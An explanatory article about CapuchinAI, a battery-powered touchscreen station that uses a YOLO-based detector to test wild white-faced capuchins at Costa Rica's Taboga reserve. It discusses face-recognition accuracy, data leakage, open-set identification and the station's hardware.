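# CapuchinAI: automated cognitive testing of wild capuchin monkeys

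## Why wild capuchins are hard to test, and what CapuchinAI is

CapuchinAI is a portable touchscreen station for testing how wild monkeys learn, remember and make choices. Federico Sánchez Vargas, Sai Rakshith Potluri, Jacob Abernethy and Marcela Benítez described it in the *American Journal of Primatology* on 28 July 2026, after a two-week trial with white-faced capuchins in a Costa Rican forest. *In This Costa Rican Forest, Monkeys Come Face-to-Face With A.I* (Anthes, 2026) covered the work in the New York Times the same day. Benítez, the senior author, is a primatologist at Emory University in Atlanta, and Sánchez Vargas is her doctoral student. Abernethy is a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, where Potluri was a graduate research assistant before he became a software engineer.

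Emory University's *AI Opens New Era in Cognitive Studies of Wild Primates* describes the station as a wooden box about 20 inches (50 centimetres) tall. It holds a webcam, a touchscreen, a very small computer and a motorised food dispenser, and it runs on a battery. Software checks the webcam's picture for capuchins and starts a video recording when it finds one. The screen shows a plain blue square, and if the monkey touches it, a slice of dried banana drops out. The monkey has to learn to link the touch with the food, which psychologists call associative learning. CapuchinAI 1.0, the version used in the forest, offered only this task. Any capuchin could set it off, and every touch earned food. The team intends later versions to recognise the individual monkey at the screen and give it its own test.

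Sixteen monkeys tried the box and ten learned to work it. The researchers' larger aim is to learn why some monkeys are better than others at certain mental tasks, and whether being better benefits them. *In this Costa Rican forest, monkeys come face-to-face with AI*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, gives two of their questions. Does a severe drought early in life affect how a monkey's mind develops? Does a good short-term memory help it find food? To answer either question, researchers need test scores and life histories from the same animals, and those two kinds of data usually come from different places.

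### What a laboratory controls and what it removes

Test scores mostly come from captive animals, because in captivity the researcher can decide which animals take the test, on what equipment and for how long. *Endogenous cortisol correlates with performance under pressure on a working memory task* describes a typical arrangement, with 20 tufted capuchins (a related species) at Georgia State University. The monkeys had learned to walk into individual chambers, 60 centimetres long and 35 wide, attached to their home enclosure. A monkey in a chamber could still see and hear its groupmates, but it had a joystick and computer to itself, and it could typically choose to come in on any day of the week. The researchers always knew which monkey was working and could give it the same problem again the next day. Captivity also allows more time for testing. The rhesus macaques in *Can monkeys and apes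 use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?* had a touchscreen on the enclosure door for about six hours a day.

Tests on captive monkeys leave out the conditions that wild monkeys live in. The Georgia State capuchins always had water, and nobody withheld food to make them work. This is humane and does no harm for many questions, but a monkey that never runs short of food or water cannot show whether a good memory helps monkeys survive a dry season. Researchers call this a problem of ecological validity, meaning how far a test result reflects behaviour in the animal's normal surroundings. An accurate result from a test chamber can still be a poor guide to how the same species behaves in a forest.

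Captive work also uses a narrow set of animals. *State of the Field* (Nelson, Alvarez and colleagues) cites a review which found that a handful of species, often at the same study site, account for much of the research on primate cognition, and that small samples limit what researchers can infer. The macaque study above reported on two macaques and one bonobo.

Observers in the wild, by contrast, see monkeys forage, fight and raise young as they normally would, but must wait for the behaviour they want to study. For *Intergroup Encounters Among Wild White-Faced Capuchins (Cebus imitator)*, Kovalaskas, Colosimo and colleagues (2026) followed one or two groups at a time in the forest where CapuchinAI later had its trial, from about 5:30 in the morning until the monkeys settled for the night. In 4,984 hours over four years, they saw 218 meetings between rival groups, or roughly one every 23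 hours. Open conflicts between two individuals were so rare that the team could identify the top male and top female in a group but could not clearly rank the rest.

Mental abilities are even harder to infer from behaviour. A capuchin that walks straight to a fruiting tree may remember where it is, but it may also have smelled the fruit or followed another monkey there. Researchers can tell these explanations apart with an experiment in which only memory would help.

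One compromise is to catch wild animals and bring them to the equipment. In *Using touchscreen equipped operant chambers to study animal cognition*, Seitz, McCune and colleagues (2021) did this with great-tailed grackles, training them to use a touchscreen inside a small enclosure. Animals tested this way grew up in the wild, but they take the test away from their normal lives. Benítez's team takes the equipment to the capuchins instead, because a capuchin's place in its group is a large part of what she wants to study, and capture would separate it from that group.

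Researchers testing monkeys in the forest have to find a willing participant, identify it, give it a standard task and keep a reliable record, all of which take little effort in a test chamber.

Even captive capuchins are often unwilling to be tested. *The use of individual, social, and animated cue information by capuchin monkeys* reports that, of the 35 capuchins available at Edinburgh Zoo, 17 took part, four began touchscreen training but came too seldom to continue, and 14 never took part. Wild monkeys have had no such training and have many other things to do in the forest. Researchers usually attract them with food, but enough food in one spot changes where the monkeys go. The Taboga team used dried slices of a type of banana that the monkeys already forage for, in amounts that The Leakey Foundation's *Capuchin AI* describes as too small to alter their movements.

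Researchers need to know which monkey produced each score so they can link it to that animal's life history. In a closed chamber, they know which monkey is inside. At an open box, monkeys arrive in any order, sometimes several together, and one can push in halfway through another's turn. The task also has to use the same picture, rule and reward each time, or an apparent difference between two monkeys may only reflect differences in how they were tested. Finally, the record has to show what was on the screen, what the monkey did and when, without relying on an observer's notes.

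A touchscreen with a camera largely meets the need for a standard task and a reliable record. The first requirement depends on what the monkeys choose to do, and the banana encourages them. Identifying each monkey is the hardest requirement to meet.

### The monkeys of Taboga

White-faced capuchins (*Cebus imitator*) live in groups with several adults of each sex. Females stay in the group they were born in, while males leave. Group members form alliances and work together to defend territory and fend off predators. Meetings with other groups can end in severe injury or death. Knowable Magazine's *Meet the capuchin monkey*, a profile of the primatologist Susan Perry, compares how young capuchins learn with how human children do. The same monkeys appear in older work as *Cebus capucinus*, because zoologists long disagreed over whether the Central American form was a species or a subspecies.

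The trial took place in the Taboga Forest Reserve, a tropical dry forest in Guanacaste province. Emory University mistakenly places the reserve in northeastern Costa Rica. Kovalaskas and colleagues, including Benítez, place it in the northwest, as do Tinsley Johnson, Benítez and colleagues (2020) in *High density of white-faced capuchins (Cebus capucinus) and habitat quality*. The 2020 paper's survey, done soon after the research project began, covered 516 hectares, including the 296-hectare official reserve. Sugarcane and rice surround almost all of this area. A river and the farm's irrigation canals hold water all year, which may be why capuchins live there at two to six times the density of other long-term study sites.

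Between 2018 and 2022, one of the study groups, Tenori, shared nearly 44 percent of its range with another, Palmas. A testing station in the shared area could attract monkeys from either group. Males that change groups also make testing harder, because a monkey whose face nobody has filmed before can turn up at any time.

Sánchez Vargas's figure of 100 capuchins at the field site cannot cover the whole forest, and more plausibly covers the groups that the project follows closely. Tinsley Johnson and colleagues estimated 187 capuchins there in 2018 and 2019, and thought this was low because they had no access to part of the woodland and probably undercounted the shyer groups. Kovalaskas and colleagues count about 12 groups in the reserve. Three have been fully habituated since 2017, and the largest of these had up to 40 members.

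A habituated group has grown used to human observers, so people can stand nearby without the monkeys fleeing or threatening them. Habituating a wild group takes patient following, and without it nobody could watch a monkey at a touchscreen from close by or tell which monkey it was. The CapuchinAI trial used two habituated groups. Accounts of the trial also use the term for the monkeys' growing used to the box itself, which is a separate process because a group at ease with people can still be wary of a new object that smells of banana.

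The people these monkeys tolerate belong to Capuchinos de Taboga, a research project that Benítez co-directs and that set up its site in June 2017. The project says its database runs from 2017 to the present, so it covered about eight years at the time of the trial. Emory University refers to "decades" of observations on individual lives, which may reflect the work of two Costa Rican field biologists on the team, who have a combined total of more than 40 years' experience with white-faced capuchins in the region.

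This matters a good deal for the drought question. The team has recorded births to within a week only since October 2017, and it estimates the ages of older monkeys from their physical features. *High temperatures are associated with decreased immune system performance* sampled 54 known monkeys at Taboga, including some thought to be as old as 35. Nobody recorded the early lives of those older animals. In the summer of 2025, the capuchins that the project had documented from birth were at most seven years old, and a male of that age is not yet an adult.

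### Detecting a capuchin and knowing which one

A field assistant who has followed a group for years can recognize its members on sight. Software has to split this into two jobs, species detection (deciding whether a capuchin is in view) and individual identification (deciding which known capuchin it is). Species detection is enough to start a camera and to keep the station from switching on for a coati, a raccoon relative that also breaks into boxes. The station needs individual identification to resume a monkey's test where that monkey left off, or to cut off one that has already had its share of the banana.

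The project has software for both jobs, and the two are easy to confuse. Abernethy and Potluri built a face-recognition model, MultipleCapuchins, that tells six known monkeys apart. The figure of 97 percent that appears in nearly every account of CapuchinAI refers to this model. But it covers only six of the 100 monkeys, and the team had no good footage of most of the others, so Sánchez Vargas simplified the model for the trial to recognise capuchins in general. The station would film any monkey that came, and the team would later use the footage to train the model on more faces.

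Several accounts confuse the model that recognizes individual monkeys with the simpler version used at the station. Emory University first describes a system that gives each monkey a task tailored to it, and explains the simplification only further down. The Leakey Foundation goes further, saying that the station identified individuals with 97 percent accuracy during the two-week trial. The summary of the researchers' preprint, *CapuchinAI 1.0*, says that the model recognizes individuals and that the station used "a version of this model" to detect an approaching monkey and present a basic task. The Tico Times' *Costa Rica’s Wild Capuchin Monkeys Are Using AI Touchscreens* also makes this distinction. In the forest, then, the software detected that a capuchin was at the screen, and the names of the 16 monkeys must have come from people who knew them.

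### From seed grant to journal paper

The plan from the start was to identify individual monkeys. In July 2022 Georgia Tech announced that Benítez and Abernethy had won one of the first grants from AI.Humanity, a programme it runs with Emory. Their proposal, "AI Forest: Cognition in the Wild", described stations that would recognise and track wild monkeys in real time and follow their mental abilities over the long term. Emory Anthropology (2022) reports that the grant was $100,000. Later funding came from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, the National Science Foundation, the Leakey Foundation, the Lewis and Clark Fund and an Emory research centre.

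The six-monkey model was the first product of the grant. Sánchez Vargas, who had studied evolutionary biology and psychology and was not an expert programmer, came to Emory in 2023 and took on the job of turning the model into a device that could stand in a forest and dispense food. He and Benítez built the box in her garage and took it to Taboga in the summer of 2025, during Guanacaste's wet season, which averages about nine millimetres of rain a day.

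The preprint followed in November 2025. In March 2026, Sánchez Vargas won a student prize for a poster on the project at the American Association of Biological Anthropologists' meeting in Denver (Emory Anthropology, *Federico Sánchez Vargas wins AABA conference award*, 2026). When the journal paper came out that July, the team was weeks away from its next pilot, with a model trained to tell individual monkeys apart at the station.

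## How the model tells six capuchins apart

Abernethy and Potluri trained MultipleCapuchins on high-quality GoPro footage of six wild capuchins at testing platforms in Taboga. Undergraduates at Emory and Georgia Tech went through thousands of stills and videos, drew a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each face and tagged it with the monkey's name. The monkeys that Emory University shows with these boxes include Pele, Pedro, Pio and Pesto.

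Drawing the boxes is quick. Vogg, Nuske and colleagues (2026) drew roughly 1,500 in two hours for *PriMAT*, a system for tracking wild primates on video. Adding names is harder because the labeller has to know the monkeys. For *TMacaque-FaceNet*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three researchers who knew a group of Tibetan macaques well to score the labels on its pictures out of 100. The score averaged 88.7 in the first round and reached 97 only after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and removed the ambiguous pictures. Wrong labels train the network to make mistakes, and during testing they can cause correct answers to be counted as wrong.

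### From a video frame to a name

The researchers trained YOLOv7, a neural network from the open-source YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, on the labelled pictures. During training, the network predicts boxes and names for each picture. The training program compares these with the human labels and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection many times. Yang, Wang and Cléry (2026), in *A real-time, multi-animal model for automatic face detection and identification*, trained a later YOLO version on captive marmosets and got their best results after about 180 passes.

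For each face it finds in a new frame, the trained model returns a box, a name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers can find out how often names with a given score are right only by checking many of them against the monkeys' true identities, because a score of 0.9 does not mean that the name is right 90% of the time.

Many older systems needed two networks, one to find the face and another to identify it. *A Dataset and Application for Facial Recognition of Individual Gorillas* (Brookes, 2020) used a single network, an earlier version of YOLO, to do both for seven gorillas at Bristol Zoo. MultipleCapuchins takes the same approach.

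YOLO finds faces and identifies the monkeys at the same time. It divides the picture into several grids, with fine grids for small faces and coarse grids for large ones, and each grid cell produces a few candidate boxes. In YOLOv7, each candidate consists of eleven numbers. Four give the box's position and size, one rates how likely the box is to contain a face, and six score the possible identities, one for each monkey. If a candidate scores 0.95 for containing a face, 0.98 for Pedro and 0.03 for Pio, the confidence that it shows Pedro is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93.

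The network computes all the candidate boxes in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live video. Most of them cover leaves or empty platform and score close to zero, so the software drops them. One face usually produces several overlapping boxes with high scores, so the software keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that cover nearly the same area. Overlap is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. Researchers also use this measure to check the model's accuracy, commonly counting a box as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box is at least 0.5.

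### What the 97 percent counts

*CapuchinAI 1.0* reports precision and recall above 97 percent on still images, recorded video and live footage. Precision is the share of the model's identifications that are correct, while recall is the share of a monkey's appearances in which the model names it.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 faces, 200 are Pedro's. The model labels 199 faces "Pedro", of which 195 are his and four are other monkeys'. Precision for Pedro is therefore 195 out of 199, or 98 percent. The model misses five of his 200 faces, either by labeling them as another monkey or by not detecting them, so recall is 195 out of 200, or 97.5 percent.

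A model can have high precision and low recall, or the reverse. If it labeled a face "Pedro" only when the picture was perfect, all of those labels might be correct, but it could still miss half his visits. If it labeled every face "Pedro", its recall for him would be 100 percent and its precision 20 percent. High scores on both measures rule out these strategies, so together they are more informative than the single "97 percent accuracy" in most accounts of the project.

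In a study of individual differences, poor accuracy on one monkey matters more than the average, which can hide it. If the model scored 99 percent on five of the capuchins and 87 percent on the sixth, the average would still be 97 percent. Gao and colleagues had a similar result with the Tibetan macaques. Their model reached 96 percent overall but only 87 percent for one 15-year-old female, and when it got her wrong, it mostly mistook her for another female of the same age.

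Precision also depends on how often each monkey visits. In the invented test, the model mislabelled four of the 800 faces of other monkeys as Pedro, or one in 200. If only 20 of the next 1,000 faces were Pedro's, the same error rates would mean that the model identified him correctly 19 or 20 times and mislabelled about five other faces as his. Precision for Pedro would fall from 98 percent to about 80 percent. Dominant monkeys may visit a feeding station far more often than timid ones, in which case a larger share of the timid monkeys' records would be wrong.

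### Whether the test pictures were really new

Researchers test a model on pictures that they kept out of its training. This is easy to get wrong with video. At 30 frames a second, a monkey that sits at a platform for ten seconds appears in 300 pictures, many of them almost the same. If someone sets aside a random fifth of the frames for testing, nearly every test frame has a near-duplicate in the training set, with the same pose and the same shadow across the face. Because of this problem, called data leakage, the network can score well by matching near-duplicates without having learned much about the monkey.

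The risk is common. *WildlifeReID-10k* (2024), which presents a collection of pictures of about 10,000 animals, found that almost every available dataset either had no standard split between training and test pictures or used a random one that ignored how the pictures were taken. The one exception, a set of sea turtle photographs, was split by date, with earlier pictures used for training and later ones for testing.

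The usual remedy is to split the material by event. For photographs from motion-triggered cameras, *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) keeps all frames from one burst on the same side of the split. Even careful splitting leaves some overlap. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of British wildlife pictures, grouped its images and then checked for near-duplicates across the split. It found none, but 16 to 18 percent of the held-out images shared a camera view with a training image, showing either a different animal or the same scene at another time.

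A shared view matters because a network can identify an animal from anything in the picture that correlates with its identity. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) tested recognition systems on views that kept only cues such as the background or the animal's outline. The systems still picked the right individual more often than chance. At Taboga, if a capuchin always used the same platform, the network could identify it by the platform's planks.

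Gao and colleagues checked which parts of a picture their model relied on by blurring a picture of one macaque and restoring it bit by bit, starting with the pixels the model weighted most. With a tenth of the pixels restored, the model's confidence in her identity was about 7 percent. With a quarter restored, including nearly all of her face, it was 89 percent. This is good evidence that the model used her face, though it comes from a single animal.

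The live footage is the most reassuring part of the MultipleCapuchins result, because no frame from a live camera can already have been in the training set. The strength of this evidence depends on where and when the researchers filmed. A live test at the same platforms in the same week would rule out overlap with the training frames, but it would be weak evidence of how well the model works in another season or with another camera.

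Several things make the station's pictures differ from the ones the network learned from. Forest light changes by the minute, and a monkey may show the camera only half its face or press its mouth against the screen. The training footage came from GoPros, whereas the station has a webcam, which may sit at a different height and blur movement more.

Faces change too, especially in young animals. Yang and colleagues trained a model on twin marmosets at seven months and tested it on videos of them at 11 and 16 months. They report that it could still identify the twins from their faces, but they recommend training on pictures from both youth and adulthood. Tibetan macaques' faces darken as they age, and Gao and colleagues suggest this is why their model confused a 17-year-old male with a 25-year-old male. A project that follows capuchins for years will have to keep adding new pictures of the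 monkeys already on file.

### Six names in a forest of a hundred

All the tests described so far assume that the animal in the picture is one the model was trained on, which is called closed-set recognition. But MultipleCapuchins can name only six of the 100 or so capuchins at the field site. It therefore needs open-set recognition, which means identifying those six and detecting when a face belongs to none of them.

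A YOLO network trained to recognize six monkeys has no built-in way to label a seventh as unknown. It will give a stranger a high score for "contains a face" because the stranger is also a capuchin. One of the six names will score higher than the others, and if that score is high enough, the network will label the stranger with that name, such as Pedro. A test that includes only the six known monkeys cannot reveal this error.

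The simplest way to avoid giving a stranger one of the six names is to set a confidence threshold. The software accepts a name only if its score is above, say, 0.8, and otherwise reports an unknown monkey. A higher threshold rejects more strangers, but it is also more likely to reject a known monkey, such as Pedro, when the light is poor.

This invented example shows the trade-off between rejecting strangers and keeping known monkeys' visits. Suppose 100 capuchins make 10 visits each, so the six known monkeys make 60 visits and strangers make 940. A threshold that rejects 90 percent of strangers' visits still records 94 of them under known monkeys' names. If the model also names the known monkeys correctly 58 times, more than 60 percent of the names in the record are wrong. Suppose a higher threshold rejects 99 percent of strangers' visits, but also 12 of the 60 visits by known monkeys. The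 record then holds 48 correct names and about nine wrong ones, so about one name in six is still wrong. A station near the six monkeys' own group would record a smaller share of wrong names, because strangers would make up fewer of its visitors.

When the model misidentifies a monkey, that monkey's answers go into another's test record, so the threshold has to suit the use. A researcher who can check doubtful videos afterwards may prefer a high one.

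Another approach compares faces instead of choosing from a fixed list of names. A network turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training pushes embeddings of the same animal together and those of different animals apart. To identify a face, the software finds the closest embeddings in a gallery of known animals. If none is close enough, it treats the face as a stranger's. Users can add a monkey by storing some of its embeddings, without retraining the whole network. Vogg and colleagues, whose own lemur model works only for known individuals, recommend this kind of method where strangers may appear.

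Schall, Knöfel and colleagues (2025) tested face recognition on a large wild population in *GorillaWatch*. They collected 738 videos of 135 gorillas from cameras in the Republic of Congo. The software had to pick each of 16 gorillas, none of them used in training, out of a gallery of 118. For every test picture, the researchers removed from the gallery all pictures of that group taken at the same place on the same day, to prevent leakage from pictures of the same scene. One of their best models ranked the right gorilla first 77.6 percent of the time. I think this result is a better guide to face recognition across a forest than any score on a handful of animals.

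However, every gorilla in that test had a match in the gallery, so the score does not measure how well the model rejects unfamiliar animals. *DS@GT AnimalCLEF* (2025) describes a test with 404 known animals and 216 new to the model, with one score for identifying the known animals and another for recognising the others as new. A model that names every animal, or rejects every animal, cannot do well on both. To run a similar test at Taboga, the researchers would need only some footage of capuchins that they had deliberately left out of training.

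Training the model on more monkeys leaves fewer outside the training set but makes identification harder, because the number of pairs it could confuse rises from 15 with six monkeys to 4,950 with 100. Some of those pairs will be close relatives, since female capuchins stay in the group they were born in. The macaques that Gao and colleagues' model mixed up were mostly of the same sex and similar in age, and the pair it confused most were probably also related.

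Adding more monkeys also means labelling more pictures. The macaque study used 3,385 pictures of 18 animals, an average of 188 each, and dropped a nineteenth animal for which it had only 47. At the same average, a model for 100 capuchins would need nearly 19,000 pictures, including many of the shy animals that seldom come near a camera.

Software can take over part of this work. Vogg and colleagues trained a first model on 315 pictures of lemurs, ran it on new recordings and kept the correct results, which gave them 782 pictures for the next round. *Self-supervised Learning on Camera Trap Footage Yields a Strong Universal Face Embedder* (2025) trains a model on unnamed chimpanzee faces, relying on the fact that a face followed through one video belongs to one animal. Either method could use the Taboga station's recordings.

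### Voting over several frames

The camera records many frames of a monkey at the screen, and the software can combine the identifications from each one. Yang and colleagues take the most common name in 30 frames, about one second of video. Vogg and colleagues follow each lemur through a clip and add up the confidence scores, giving extra weight to high scores so a few clear views can outweigh many poor ones.

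In theory, a majority vote over five frames greatly reduces errors. Suppose the model gets 3 percent of frames wrong and each error is independent of the others. The vote fails only if at least three frames are wrong. There are ten ways to choose three bad frames, so the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.03³ × 0.97². Adding the much smaller chances of four and five brings the total to about 0.03 percent, or roughly one vote in 3,900.

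Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, though. Five consecutive frames take a sixth of a second, and a shadow over the monkey's eyes in the first will still be there in the fifth. In the extreme case, the 3 percent of wrong frames all come from 3 percent of visits in which the model is wrong in every frame, so voting still gives the wrong name for those visits.

In the old zoo study, the real gain fell between these extremes. Combining five frames raised Brookes's precision from 91.0 to 95.4 percent, which cut the share of wrong names roughly in half. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote would have cut it to well under 1 percent. The comparison is rough because Brookes chose the name with the highest confidence instead of counting votes. But three frames worked almost as well as ten, which also suggests that the extra frames added little new information.

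Frames from different moments in a visit should help more, since the monkey may have turned its head or moved out of the shade. The software must then confirm that the frames show the same monkey, which is difficult when one capuchin shoves another aside. Voting also doesn't solve the problem of strangers, because a seventh monkey that looks like Pedro is likely to look like him in every frame.

### How other primate systems compare

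The model's 97 percent result for six capuchins is similar to recent results for small groups of primates, but the systems perform different tasks under different conditions.

| System | Animals | What the model names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultipleCapuchins, in *CapuchinAI 1.0* | 6 wild capuchins | A face in a frame | Over 97% precision and recall |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 captive adult marmosets | A face or collar beads in a frame | 93.2% precision, 96.4% recall |
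| Gao and colleagues | 18 wild Tibetan macaques | A cropped face | 96.3% accuracy |
| Vogg and colleagues | 6 or 7 wild lemurs | An animal followed through a clip | 84% of 92 tracks |
| Schall and colleagues | 16 wild gorillas, in a gallery of 118 | A face from a different encounter | 77.6% right at first choice |

The marmosets had the easiest conditions. They came to a camera about ten centimetres from the cage door, and the test pictures were a random fifth of the labelled ones, which risks leakage between the training and test sets. They also wore coloured beads on their collars, and the live program gives the beads more weight than the face. Reviewers of the preprint by Yang and colleagues objected that identification relied heavily on the beads and worked less well from faces alone, particularly for twins. The published version adds videos of a young marmoset without its collar, which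 the model still identified correctly. It also includes a rare comparison with people. Animal health technicians who saw the marmosets daily named them correctly about 96 percent of the time, while laboratory staff ranged from 25 to 80 percent.

The macaque study is the closest match for the work at Taboga. It also identified wild animals without collars, but three times as many of them. Its test pictures came from different videos than its training pictures. The 96.3 percent accuracy comes from the best of 20 training runs, so it is a little higher than the model's typical result, but the model also correctly identified 86 of 90 newly collected pictures. The researchers had fed the macaques maize, which probably led more of them to face the camera, as banana does at a capuchin station.

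The lemurs' 84 percent is lower than these figures, but the task was harder. The model had to identify an animal over a whole stretch of video, in which its face and collar might barely be visible. However, Vogg and colleagues had removed the clips in which their tracking software confused one lemur with another.

More animals do not always mean a lower score. Gao and colleagues cite a system that reached 83 percent on 42 wild Japanese macaques and another that reached 98.7 percent on 80 red-bellied lemurs, whose faces have much clearer markings. As more capuchins are added, the model's score will therefore depend a good deal on how much their faces differ. The station should help. Vogg and colleagues single out a camera pointing out from a feeding device as one of the settings where automatic identification could already be useful.

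## How the station detects, displays and rewards

Abernethy and Potluri developed the six-monkey model to run on a laptop. Sánchez Vargas had good footage of only a few monkeys, so he could not extend the model to every capuchin that might come to a box in the forest. He told Emory University that he instead "dumbed it down" to recognise any capuchin and only capuchins.

### From six names to one

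This change uses a flaw in individual identification. The six-monkey network also gives high face scores to unfamiliar capuchins, which is correct for species detection. The faces the students had labelled could therefore serve as examples of capuchins in general, although they came from only six animals.

A programmer could make the change in two ways. One is to replace all six names in the labels with "capuchin" and retrain the network. Each candidate box would then need six numbers instead of eleven, because one "capuchin" score would replace the six identity scores. The other way is to leave the network as it is and count any of the six names as a detection.

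Getting the software to respond only to capuchins is harder. A network trained only on capuchin faces may also score a coati's face highly. The usual remedy is to add pictures of other animals and empty platforms to the training set, with no boxes drawn on them, so that the network is penalized for every face it reports there. Emory University says that the software kept the station from switching on for other wildlife. The 97 percent figure measures how well the original model told six monkeys apart, so it cannot be used as an error rate for this detector.

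A detector with a simpler task can also use a smaller network. Ranjan, Kothawade and colleagues (2026), in *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?*, trained twelve YOLO networks of three sizes to tell dead salmon from live ones in a fish tank. The networks' main accuracy scores differed by at most about one percentage point, and the smallest networks did as well as the largest. Dead salmon float belly up, so the task may be easier than finding a capuchin among leaves. But the result suggests that a detector with one or two categories need not be large, which is important on a small computer. Reducing six names to one barely speeds up a network by itself, because the names affect only the last layer.

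### How the station collects training video

The simplified detector also lets the team collect the footage it lacked. People who know the monkeys can identify the animal in each clip the station records, and the team can use the labelled clips to train a model that tells more individuals apart. After the trial, the researchers began doing this with their videos of the 16 monkeys that came to the box.

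Naming the monkey in a clip takes less work than labelling separate photographs. If one monkey is alone at the screen for ten seconds, a single name covers every frame, and the detector has already drawn a rough box around the face. The frames are also more suitable than the old GoPro footage because they come from the same webcam, at the same height and distance, as the images the later model will process.

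The collection will still be lopsided. Bold monkeys that come every day will contribute hundreds of clips, while most of the 100 capuchins at the site have yet to appear in any. The detector also adds bias. If it tends to miss capuchins in deep shade or in profile, the station will record fewer of those views, and the next model will have few examples of them to learn from. Letting the camera keep recording after the first detection helps, since a monkey detected face-on will soon turn its head.

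### One visit, step by step

Two Python programs run the station. The first passes each frame from the webcam to the detector and starts recording video if the detector finds a capuchin. The second uses pygame, a free set of tools for making games, to display the blue square. It detects when a monkey touches the square and sends a signal to the motor circuit. The motor then turns the dispenser, which drops a slice of banana into a tray below the screen.

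Nautilus' *What Happens When You Put an AI-Powered Banana Casino in a Monkey Reserve?* (2026) adds that the screen turns on when the software detects a monkey's face. The camera program must therefore pass its result to the screen program in some way. In the simplified sketch below, which is not the team's own code, the two share a single yes-or-no value:

```
PROGRAM 1: CAMERA
repeat:
    frame = next picture from webcam
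    if detector finds a capuchin in frame:
        capuchin_here = yes
        start recording, if not already recording
    else if no capuchin for the last 10 seconds:
        capuchin_here = no
        stop recording

PROGRAM 2: SCREEN
repeat:
    if capuchin_here = yes:
        show blue square
        if screen is touched:
            save the time of the touch
            turn motor to release one slice
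    else:
        show nothing
```

In the sketch, the camera program outputs only whether a capuchin is present, not which one, and the screen program responds to every touch in the same way. To give each monkey its own test, the team would have to replace the yes-or-no value with the monkey's name, and the screen program would have to look up that monkey's task and check whether the touch was correct.

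The ten-second wait (an invented figure) covers moments when the detector fails to detect the monkey. A capuchin that presses its lips to the screen may hide most of its face from the webcam just as it earns its food, and without a wait the blue square could vanish.

Both programs run at the same time on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about half the size of an iPhone. Detection is slow and touches are brief, so a single program doing everything in turn might not handle a touch until it had finished detection on the current frame. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026) describes a camera system on a Raspberry Pi 5 that divides its work similarly. One process searches the video for objects while another spends about 43 seconds writing a text alert, without slowing the camera.

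The frame rate depends heavily on the hardware. *YOLOv7* (Wang, Bochkovskiy and Liao, 2022) introduced the family of networks that the capuchin model belongs to, and one of the larger versions processed 56 frames a second on a V100, a graphics processor for data centres. A Raspberry Pi is far slower. Ranjan and colleagues got about 7 frames a second from their smallest network on a Raspberry Pi 5 and about 1 from their largest, but they did not test YOLOv7. The system with the text alerts needed about two seconds per frame on the Pi's own processor, and 65 milliseconds after its developers added a chip for running neural networks.

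A detector that takes a second or two per frame is fast enough to notice a monkey that stays to investigate a box. It may be too slow for a later version that has to keep up when one monkey pushes another aside. In a second, the first monkey can leave and the second can touch the screen, and the software would still identify the second monkey as the first.

### The box and its parts

The touchscreen measures 15 inches (38 centimetres) diagonally, and the blue square covers it, so even a monkey that has never seen a screen will hit the target with almost any poke at the front of the box. The screen also registers lips, so a capuchin that explores new things with its mouth can earn food as easily as one that uses its hands. Later tasks will also need the screen's width to keep two coloured squares far enough apart that a careless swipe does not hit both.

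Benítez and Sánchez Vargas built the box from pine boards, which they could cut to fit the parts inside. It is about 20 inches tall, small enough to carry to a new site. They bought the boards, deck sealant, rubber insulating strips and plastic piping from a hardware shop. The sealant keeps rain out of the wood and the rubber closes the gaps, which helps protect the electronics in Guanacaste's wet season.

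A tightly closed box also traps heat. In the fish study, a Raspberry Pi 5 without a fan passed 80°C within minutes of continuous detection, and its processor slowed down to prevent damage. With a fan and a metal heat sink, it stayed below 70°C. Any copy of the station will need a way to let warm air out without letting in rain or ants. A short bench trial may not reveal overheating, so running the station for hours in hot weather would be a better test.

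Emory's TechLab helped Sánchez Vargas 3D-print the dispenser. Standard dispensers in animal laboratories release small, dry pellets of equal size, while slices of dried banana vary in shape and can stick together. *ForageFeeder*, an automatic feeder for gorillas, solves the same problem with wet chunks of fruit and vegetables by holding each serving in its own compartment, which a motor opens in turn. 3D printing lets a researcher design a dispenser to suit the food the animals like, and print a replacement if a part breaks.

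A battery pack lets the team run the station where there is no electricity. One charge lasts eight hours, perhaps two-thirds of the monkeys' day. Most of the power probably goes to the computer and the screen. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (Kumar, Peelam and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Raspberry Pi 4 uses 7.5 watts when running a YOLO detector and 2.7 watts when idle. Eight hours at 7.5 watts takes 60 watt-hours for the computer alone, without the screen and the motor, which is about as much as a laptop battery holds.

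The railway system, built to warn train drivers of elephants on the line, saves power by keeping its camera off until a motion sensor and a distance sensor both indicate that something has arrived. This cut unnecessary image processing by about half. A similar sensor could let the capuchin station run longer each day, though the monkey would wait slightly longer for the screen.

Sánchez Vargas says low cost was important to the team. Kumar and colleagues put the price of a Raspberry Pi 4 at about $55, and the gorilla feeder, which has no touchscreen, had a target cost of about $400 for the whole device. The journal paper includes a guide to the code and a building plan, so other groups can make the station without buying specialised laboratory equipment.

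### Where the loop can fail

The known problems in the forest came from animals attacking the box. Some capuchins tried to break it open, and The Star describes one that climbed on top, slapped it and bit around the opening where the banana came out. Coatis also tampered with the box, but it survived all the attacks. The opening is the hardest part to protect because it has to let food out and smells of banana.

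The detector could also miss a capuchin that is facing away or sitting in shadow. At one frame a second, the detector has about five chances to find a monkey that stays for five seconds. If it finds the monkey in 70 percent of frames, and its errors are independent, it will miss all five times in about one in 400 visits. But errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the true rate would be higher, and a monkey with its back to the camera could go unnoticed for the whole visit.

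If the station fails to detect a monkey, the animal may touch a blank screen and learn that touching it brings no reward. The miss also leaves no video, so the team can use the clips to count false triggers but not missed capuchins. To count the misses, they need an observer's notes or a second camera that records continuously.

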